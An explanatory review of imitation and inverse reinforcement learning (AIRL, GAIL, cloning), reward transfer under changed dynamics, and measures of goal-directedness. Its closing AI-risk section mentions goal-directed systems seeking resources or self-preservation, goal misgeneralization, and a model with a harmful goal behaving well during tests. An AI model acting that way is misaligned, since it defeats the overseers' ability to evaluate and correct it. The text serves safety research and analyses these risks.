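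The third remedy, training one network on all eight tasks together, lowered GAIL's score in the original arrangement from 0.72 to 0.37. It also lowered the clone's score with changed colors from 0.39 to 0.30, possibly because the network was using color to tell the tasks apart.

Toyer and colleagues could also have used the benchmark to test a reward by retraining an agent in each variant, but they didn't. They did try apprenticeship learning, which looks for feature weights that explain the expert's behavior. Even in the original arrangement, it scored zero or close to zero on every task except driving into a region, where it scored 0.51. They suspect the cause was the features, which came from a network trained only on images of expert behavior.

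A better reward-inferring method might still fail on the variants with new colors or positions. Its reward would also be a network that takes images as input. If that network gives the wrong value to a red block because every demonstration used a blue one, retraining will teach the agent to pursue the wrong thing.

### Learning a reward from a game screen

Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, had trouble with an earlier step, getting AIRL to imitate an expert from images at all. The input from an Atari game has 28,224 numbers, compared with 376 for the simulated Humanoid robot. With image-processing networks and few other changes, AIRL never did better than random play on Atari games.

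Much of the improvement came from training the discriminator on several recent rounds of the learner's play instead of one. With only one round, the discriminator may memorize the few examples, and its output is then little help in training the policy. The method also kept the rewards on a constant scale as the discriminator changed. In some versions, the reward network received a compressed description of the screen, learned from random play, instead of the raw image.

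AIRL learned from eight recordings of an expert trained on the true score. In Catcher, a simple game where a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions of AIRL performed about as well as the expert, although results varied a lot between runs. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the best versions scored some points, while the expert scored over 400. The agent had learned to accelerate and stay on the road but not to avoid other cars.

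These scores belong to the policy that AIRL trained alongside the reward, in the same game, so Tucker and colleagues did not test reward transfer or changed dynamics. In Enduro, a reward that doesn't account for collisions would probably teach a new agent to hit other cars too, whether or not the road changed.

### Does a new level have new dynamics?

Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov (2020), in *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, transferred a reward in games that generate a new level for each episode. In one game, the agent must find a goal in a set of connected rooms. In another, it completes three tasks: collecting red potions while avoiding other items, finding its way through a maze, and attacking an enemy from a distance.

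For an agent that knows only its position, the dynamics change between levels, since moving forward may lead to an open square in one and a wall in the next. But the agents in these experiments see a map of the level. If the map is part of the state, all the levels belong to one large environment with a single set of dynamics, and each new level is a new starting state. A frozen policy can then respond to a wall because the wall is visible. It can't respond to the changed exits in the four-state example, because S looks the same whichever way they lead.

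New levels cause a particular problem for adversarial imitation. Suppose the expert's recordings come from levels with three, five and seven objects. If the learner practices in a level with one object, the discriminator can distinguish the learner's recordings from the expert's by the number of objects, regardless of what the learner did. Its reward then gives the learner no useful guidance.

Sestini and colleagues solved this by training the learner in the same small set of levels the expert had played. They learned a state-only AIRL reward there, then used it to train a new policy on the full range of levels. They compared this policy with a frozen GAIL policy trained on the small set. The table gives average true rewards over 100 episodes on the full range.

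| Task | AIRL reward, retrained | GAIL policy, same number of levels | GAIL policy, 100 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected rooms (40 levels) | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions (20 levels) | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
| Maze (20 levels) | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged attack (20 levels) | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

The retrained policies came close to the expert's performance. In the connected rooms, 30 levels were enough for AIRL to learn a good policy on those levels, but the reward it learned didn't work on others. When AIRL learned its reward on the full range of levels from the start, 1,000 demonstrations were enough but 100 were not.

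The comparison is clearest in the connected rooms and the maze, because GAIL had nearly matched the expert on its training levels there. Its frozen policy then scored 74 percent of what the retrained policy did in the connected rooms and 24 percent in the maze. On the other two tasks, GAIL had fallen short of the expert even on its training levels, so its low scores partly reflect poor imitation.

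As in Fu and colleagues' ant experiment, the retrained agent had practice that GAIL's frozen policy lacked. Sestini and colleagues didn't include a cloned policy or retrain an agent on GAIL's discriminator. GAIL's maze score nearly doubled when it trained on 100 levels instead of 20, so some of the gap comes from the variety of training levels.

They argue that AIRL's separation of reward from shaping is essential, because AIRL did worse without the shaping term. But this version did worse even on the training levels. A state-only reward needs the shaping term to match the expert's choices, so we would expect AIRL without it to imitate poorly in any environment. The result therefore doesn't show that the shaping term makes the reward transfer.

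### Learning costs from drivers

The experts in both games were trained programs, but road networks provide many human demonstrations. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) inferred route preferences from trips people made while navigating with the app. Each state is a road segment, each action is a turn onto the next segment, and the algorithm learns a reward for each step. A new destination changes the dynamics slightly, because a different segment now ends the trip, but the other rewards stay the same.

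They chose to learn a reward for practical reasons. A policy has to specify a turn at every segment for every destination, so a table of policies grows with the square of the number of segments. A table of costs grows only in proportion to that number, which matters because the network has about 200 million states. A program can also compute the costs once, store them, and use a fast route-finding algorithm for each request, whereas a policy would have to run at every step of every route.

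Barnes and colleagues trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million from different dates. They counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. Worldwide, routes predicted from the inferred rewards were correct for 49.6 percent of car trips, compared with 42.8 percent for a baseline that used travel time and hand-tuned penalties. They report relative improvements of 15.9 percent for cars and 24.1 percent for two-wheelers, although they had no worldwide data for two-wheelers. They didn't compare their method with cloning or GAIL, and they tested it on new trips rather than on an altered road network.

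Many of the learned rewards apply only to the road where the algorithm learned them. In a comparison across nine cities, the baseline was correct for 42.7 percent of car trips. A neural network that computes rewards from features such as speed limit and road surface raised this to 46.3 percent, and adding a separate adjustable number for each road segment raised it to 50.3 percent.

In Nottingham, for example, the map data marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. The algorithm corrected the mistake by learning a large bonus for that segment. But the bonus doesn't help predict what drivers would do on a newly built road, and if someone locked the gate without updating the map, the planner would still send drivers there.

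They also found that models trained on one region were less accurate in others, which they interpret as evidence of local preferences. But a model that relied on numbers for individual road segments would also do worse on roads where it lacked those numbers, even if drivers everywhere wanted the same things.

Tran and colleagues also point out that a platform selects these routes, so the demonstrations don't necessarily show what people prefer. A driver who follows the app's directions may be demonstrating the criteria the app uses to choose routes.

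### What happens when a road closes?

Closing a road removes an action, but every other turn still leads where it did before, so a closure is easier to handle than the swapped exits in the four-state example.

Suppose a driver can turn onto Mill Street, which leads to a bridge, or take a tunnel. The trip takes 10 minutes by the bridge and 15 by the tunnel. If the driver turns onto Mill Street and can't use the bridge, a detour makes the whole trip 30 minutes. With a reward of −1 per minute and no discounting, the expert's advantages are 0 for Mill Street, −5 for the tunnel, 0 for the bridge and −20 for the detour.

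When the bridge closes, a clone that simply ignores closed roads still turns onto Mill Street, the expert's usual choice, and arrives after 30 minutes. An agent that plans with the advantages scores Mill Street plus the detour at −20 and the tunnel at −5. It takes the tunnel and arrives after 15 minutes, the best time still available.

An agent retrained on the advantage went wrong after the exits of S swapped, but with the closure the shaping terms still cancel along every remaining route. Under the maximum-entropy model, a perfect clone's log-probabilities are the advantages, so a planner could in principle handle the closure with only a cloned policy and a map.

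In practice, the clone would lack data on how bad the detour is, because an expert who follows this model takes the tunnel about once in 150 trips and practically never takes the detour. A penalty per minute inferred from ordinary trips would apply to the detour even if no one had driven it. The inferred reward is useful here because it generalizes to unfamiliar roads, which doesn't require removing the shaping.

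*A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) compares cloning, GAIL and AIRL on taxi trips in an area of Shanghai with 712 road links. Standard AIRL often produced routes that looped or took very long to reach the destination, probably because its reward did not depend on the destination. Zhao and Liang therefore gave all three methods information about the destination, such as the shortest remaining distance and the number of turns on the shortest route. Their AIRL reward can also depend on the action, since drivers may prefer going straight to turning.

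AIRL predicted routes best on every measure, though its lead over GAIL was not large. Zhao and Liang also tested destinations that were missing from the training data. Cloning did much worse than the other methods with 100 or 1,000 training trips but about as well as AIRL with 10,000, so its failure on new destinations was mostly due to a shortage of data. GAIL also did badly with 100 trips, and it improved with more data but remained behind AIRL.

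In these tests, the trained policies predicted the routes, so AIRL's lead isn't evidence that its reward can be reused. Zhao and Liang also show how the predicted routes change when they remove a road link, but the closure is hypothetical, so they have no real trips to compare with the predictions. The policy's inputs include the shortest remaining distance. If a program recalculates that distance after a closure, even a frozen policy can change its route, because the recalculation does part of the planning.

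Tran and colleagues, who searched the literature up to August 2026, found little evidence about how well such models predict responses to real interventions or transfer between road networks. Both are difficult with human data. Drivers may avoid a road because they dislike it, don't know about it or aren't allowed to use it, and a flexible reward can represent all three reasons as a low value. The review therefore recommends building known closures into the dynamics instead of giving them a large penalty, because a penalty would still leave an impossible route available.

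A real closure also affects traffic elsewhere. If thousands of drivers switch to the tunnel, the tunnel may take longer than 15 minutes. Even a correct reward for each driver would then give poor predictions unless the planner also modeled congestion.

### Text as an environment

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is a form of behavior cloning. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and training raises the probability of the tokens in example answers. When the model only writes text, the dynamics just add each token to the end of the text. A new prompt changes the starting state but not this rule, so a test on new prompts is closer to MAGICAL's changed scenes than to a moved wall.

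Restricting AIRL's reward to states would also achieve little here. The text so far contains every token the model has chosen, so a state-only reward can still favor a particular token after a particular prompt. The linked-states condition also fails, because each text has only one possible predecessor, the same text without its last token. Two texts are therefore linked only if they differ in just that token. A reward learned from demonstrations would still contain shaping, which is harmless while the model only writes text.

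The dynamics can change when the model uses a search engine, runs programs or operates a website. Suppose a model learned from recordings of people booking train tickets, and the website then swaps the functions of two buttons. A clone may keep pressing the old button. If the new page labels the buttons clearly, the model may choose correctly without retraining, like a game agent that sees a map of a new level. If the labels stay the same, the model can discover the swap only by pressing a button and seeing what happens.

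## Is it the inferred reward or the retraining that adapts?

Most of the learners that coped with changed dynamics in the maze and robot experiments had a chance to find out what had changed. In the maze with the moved wall, GAIL's policy was tested without further training, while AIRL's reward was used to train a new policy from scratch in the changed maze. The new policy found the way around the wall, and GAIL's didn't.

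The comparison changes both what the researchers carried over from the source environment and whether any learning happened in the target environment. It is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that inferring a reward gives a learner a goal it can pursue anywhere.

### What came over, and what learned

The table sorts the transfer experiments by those two choices. Planning counts as learning here, because a program that computes a new policy from known dynamics also adapts its behavior to the target.

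| Carried over | No learning in the target | Learning in the target |
|---|---|---|
| A policy | Frozen clones: Toyer and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Villin and colleagues. Frozen GAIL policies: Fu and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, Sestini and colleagues, Toyer and colleagues | Empty |
| A reward | Empty | Fu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, Ovinnikov and colleagues, Gui and Doshi, Sestini and colleagues, Hao and colleagues, Villin and colleagues |

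Every study that moved a policy froze it, and every study that moved a reward trained or computed a new policy on it.

The cell for a reward without learning has to stay empty because a reward can't control a robot by itself. It scores states and actions but doesn't choose actions.

Researchers could fill the other empty cell by moving a cloned policy to the target environment and continuing to train it, but they would need a training signal. New demonstrations from the target would work, although then the expert has done the adapting. The true reward would also work, but a learner that has it no longer needs to imitate anyone. The clone supplies only action probabilities, and retraining with their logarithms as the reward just reproduces the clone.

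A researcher could also carry over both the policy and the recovered reward, and start retraining from the old policy. This might help when gravity changes, since the robot would keep its ability to run, but it might hurt when the best route reverses. In the four-state example, the expert's policy goes right from S about once in 3,300 episodes, while an untrained policy would go right half the time. A learner that starts from the expert's policy would therefore rarely discover that the route to the goal now goes right.

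State-matching methods such as I2L fit neither row, because they carry over the expert's recordings and practice in the target.

### Changing one thing at a time

When Fu and colleagues retrained on AIRL's state-only and state-action rewards, only the state-only reward led to new behavior. Retraining alone is therefore not enough, and the content of the reward also matters.

Zhang and colleagues kept the reward fixed and changed the learner. The reward transferred well with SAC but usually not with PPO. A reward that can guide one learner to the goal may be useless to another that explores too little.

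The learner gets different information from practice and from the reward. After the exits of S swap, it learns by practice that right leads to L and G, and left to R. Practice can't tell it which of those places the expert wanted to reach. It learns that from the reward on G, which doesn't include the way there.

In Villin and colleagues' experiments, planning with a reward inferred from a single environment did worse in the worst case than a frozen clone. The planning was exact, so a weak learner can't explain this result. They also built sets of environments that all reveal the same information about the reward. Within those sets, every method performed similarly, including cloning.

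No study has run the full comparison. It would take the policy and the reward from one AIRL run and test the frozen policy, the same policy after further training on the reward, and a new policy trained on the reward. It would also include a constant reward as a control.

### Does a clone count as an agent?

Whether any of these learners pursues a goal depends on what counts as pursuing one. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its behavior if its actions had different effects.

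In their example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips to the side opposite the one it chose with probability 0.25. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the mouse instead slipped with probability 0.75, these two probabilities would swap, and an agent that wants the cheese and knows about the change would go left. By contrast, a rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

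Like the rock, a frozen clone doesn't adapt. It goes left from S whether or not left leads to the goal. A frozen GAIL policy does the same, and so does the expert's own policy if it can't learn about the swap. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a policy trained by reinforcement learning is, in general, not an agent, because it no longer responds to such changes after training. They consider the training process an agent, since it would produce a different policy in a different environment. They treat a thermostat the same way. It won't adapt if someone makes the heater cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

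Including the training process separates the methods in a different way:

- Cloning with fixed recordings still fails the test, because it produces the same clone whatever happens in the target. If the expert gives new demonstrations there, the clone changes, but only because the expert adapted.
- GAIL with the old recordings passes after the swap, because training in the target would mostly teach the learner to go right.
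- Reward transfer passes with a reward on G. It also passes with the wrong reward on L, since the new policy goes right to reach L.
- Reward transfer with a reward for the act of going left fails. It involves an inferred reward and a learner, yet the resulting policy never changes.

So a learner can infer a reward without being an agent in this sense, and it can be an agent without a reusable reward. A policy can also adapt with frozen weights. ADAIL's policy stays fixed during testing, but it receives estimates of the physics and reverses its pushes when the force on the cart changes sign.

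### Measures based on behavior

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a goal predicts what a system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), reuses the behavior model from inverse reinforcement learning. For a policy π and a utility function, which plays the role of the reward,

MEG(π) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k))].

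Here π_β is the maximum-entropy policy for that utility, β sets how reliably it chooses good actions, and k is the number of available actions. The sum is over π's decisions. A score of zero means the goal predicts the behavior no better than guessing.

In a version of the mouse example without ice, the mouse sees which side the cheese is on and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting β predicts its moves with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so its MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

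In the four-state source environment, the expert, the clone and the GAIL policy all go left from S, and all score 0.69 for both the true reward and the reward on L. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this. When a decision affects a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the decision must look at least as directed toward that state as toward the outcome. The expert's choice at S affects G only through the next state, so behavior in the source environment can't show whether the expert is aiming for L or just passing through it.

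After the exits swap, the clone heads for the dead end every time, but its score stays at 0.69. The formula allows negative values of β, so a policy that reliably picks the worst action scores as high as one that reliably picks the best. MacDermott and colleagues point this out and suggest giving a negative sign to the scores of policies that do worse than random, which would change the clone's score to −0.69.

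They also warn that every deterministic policy has the highest possible score with respect to its own actions. The four-state reward for going left has the same problem. They solve this by measuring goals over states and leaving actions out, which resembles AIRL's state-only restriction.

One of their experiments shows that the goal that best explains a policy may differ from the reward the policy maximizes. In a small grid with a cliff along one edge, they widened the goal region from one square to four and computed the optimal policy for each size. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9. MEG for the best-fitting utility over states stayed between 32 and 35, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares. A utility that rewards only those squares explains the behavior better than the true reward does. If a wall blocked the nearest squares, an agent trained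 on this narrower goal might ignore the others.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well two descriptions of a system predict its behavior. A device follows a rule from inputs to outputs, while an agent optimizes a goal but makes mistakes some of the time. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent.

We can apply their formulas to the choice at S, assuming a device's only input is that it is in S. Suppose we watch the clone go left ten times in the source. Both descriptions give this record a probability of 1/11, so the odds between them stay even. Orseau and colleagues make a similar point about thermostats, for which "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room at this temperature" are about equally simple descriptions.

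Suppose we watch five runs in the source and five after the swap, and the clone goes left every time. The device description still gives this record a probability of 1/11. The agent description gives it 1/2,772, whether we take G, L or R as the goal, because each goal fits only half of the runs. The probability that the clone is an agent falls to 1/253, or 0.4 percent. A learner that retrains on the reward for G goes left five times and then right five times. The device description gives that record a probability of 1/2,772, and the agent description with goal G gives it 1/11.

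| System | Goes right after the swap | MEG for the true reward, in the source | Probability of being an agent, after five runs in each environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen clone or GAIL policy | No | 0.69 | 0.4% |
| Reward on G, with retraining | Yes | 0.69 | 99.6% |
| Reward on L, with retraining | Yes | 0.69 | 99.6% |
| Reward for going left, with retraining | No | 0.69 | 0.4% |

The odds in the source are even because there is only one simple choice. Orseau and colleagues argue that a description in terms of goals strongly suits AlphaGo's policy network, even without any search, because its weights are a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A clone of an expert in a rich environment could look like an agent for the same reason, but it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test if the rules changed.

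### Does adapting require a model of the world?

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if a decision-maker responds well to a wide range of changes in the environment, anyone who knows its policy under each change could reconstruct a causal model of the environment. For example, an observer can vary the probability of some change and note where the best decision switches. These switching points reveal the environment's probabilities. If the policies fall slightly short of optimal, the reconstructed model has a small error that grows in proportion to the shortfall.

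A frozen policy can't meet this standard, because the theorem concerns environments where some changes alter the best decision. A reward with a learner could meet it, but the learner would learn about each new environment by practicing there. The transferred reward should contain as little as possible about the dynamics, which is why AIRL discards h. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse: an accurate causal model is enough to compute the best policy for any given utility. They assume the utility is known, but an imitation learner has to infer it.

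The theorem doesn't apply directly to the maze or the ant. It covers decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying an image, and the paper explicitly excludes Markov decision processes in which actions influence the reward through the state. So the theorem can't show that an ant that adapts to losing two legs has learned a causal model.

### Testing a language model for goals

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B language model behaves as if it has a goal. They gave it a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They used five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten grids for each combination and ten attempts per grid.

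The model's moves became less accurate as the grids got larger and had more walls. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference, which rules out some simple habits, such as always heading for one corner. But all of these changes are to the layout, which the map shows. Arghal and colleagues didn't change what the moves do, so "up" still means up, and the experiment doesn't test the kind of adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require.

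Another test is closer to the problem of the reward on L. In some grids, the model had to pick up a key to open a door blocking its way, and it always succeeded. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67 percent of the time. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in a matching grid without a key, 71 percent of the time versus 76 percent.

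The model may treat a key as valuable in itself, or it may have learned that keys in such puzzles usually matter. Its behavior in these grids can't distinguish these possibilities. Arghal and colleagues tested only one model, so their result can't show whether imitation or reward training produced the attraction to keys.

They also note that a model may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues (2025) address this by measuring goal-directedness relative to the abilities the task requires. The same caution applies to retrained robots. When PPO failed on a reward that SAC could use, the robot's failure was weak evidence about the goal in the reward.

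### What follows for AI risk

Kenton and colleagues want to detect agents partly because a system that competently pursues a goal may be dangerous in conditions its designers didn't anticipate. It may also seek resources or try to preserve itself to achieve its goal. If only reward-based methods produced such systems, developers could reduce the risk by training with imitation.

The transfer experiments provide little support for that conclusion, because they mostly compare frozen policies with retrained ones. GAIL's policy, which is trained by reinforcement learning, still failed in the altered maze. Gangwani and Peng's expert ant, trained on the true reward, did badly when they halved gravity and ran its policy unchanged. The fairer comparison is between a frozen clone and a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning. In Toyer and colleagues' benchmark, changes in friction and motor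 strength reduced the performance of cloning and GAIL by about the same small amount.

A clone may also copy an expert's ability to adapt. If the recordings include cases where an action fails and the expert tries something else, a clone that remembers the episode so far can learn to do the same, even though its training objective includes no reward. Such a clone could pass Kenton and colleagues' test with frozen weights, at least for the kinds of surprise that appear in the recordings.

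Training a policy on a reward doesn't guarantee that the policy pursues that reward. Alex Turner argues in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that rewards in reinforcement learning strengthen whatever computations led to them, and that the trained system need not seek reward itself. The experiments are consistent with this view. Even when AIRL's reward transfers, it stays outside the policy, and the researcher has to supply it again for each new environment. Suppose the exits swap, the policy is retrained on the correct reward and frozen, and the exits then swap back. The policy follows its new route into the dead end, because retraining taught it that route but not how to find another. This doesn't settle Turner's claim for larger systems, which train on many tasks and might learn to represent goals and plan toward them.

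A goal that carries over can still be the wrong goal. After the way out of L closes, an agent retrained on the reward for L pursues L competently and never reaches G. When it adapted to the first change, the swapped exits, it would have seemed to have learned the expert's goal. MacDermott and colleagues call such goals spurious because they predict behavior in familiar conditions but fail when conditions shift. They cite Langosco and colleagues (2022) on this problem, known as goal misgeneralization.

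Retraining on the wrong goal can be worse than not adapting. In the variant of the example where going right strains a motor, the agent that inferred a state-only reward scored −11.9, whereas a clone that kept going left would have scored 0.

More varied tests help distinguish the two rewards. In the unsolvable version of the example, where neither exit leads to G, an expert with the true reward acts at random, while an expert with the reward on L doesn't. Arghal and colleagues say that an observer who can design environments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the agent behaves optimally and generalizes perfectly, but they consider those conditions unlikely for language models. They also warn that a system with a harmful goal might behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal, so they examine the model's internal activations as well as its moves.
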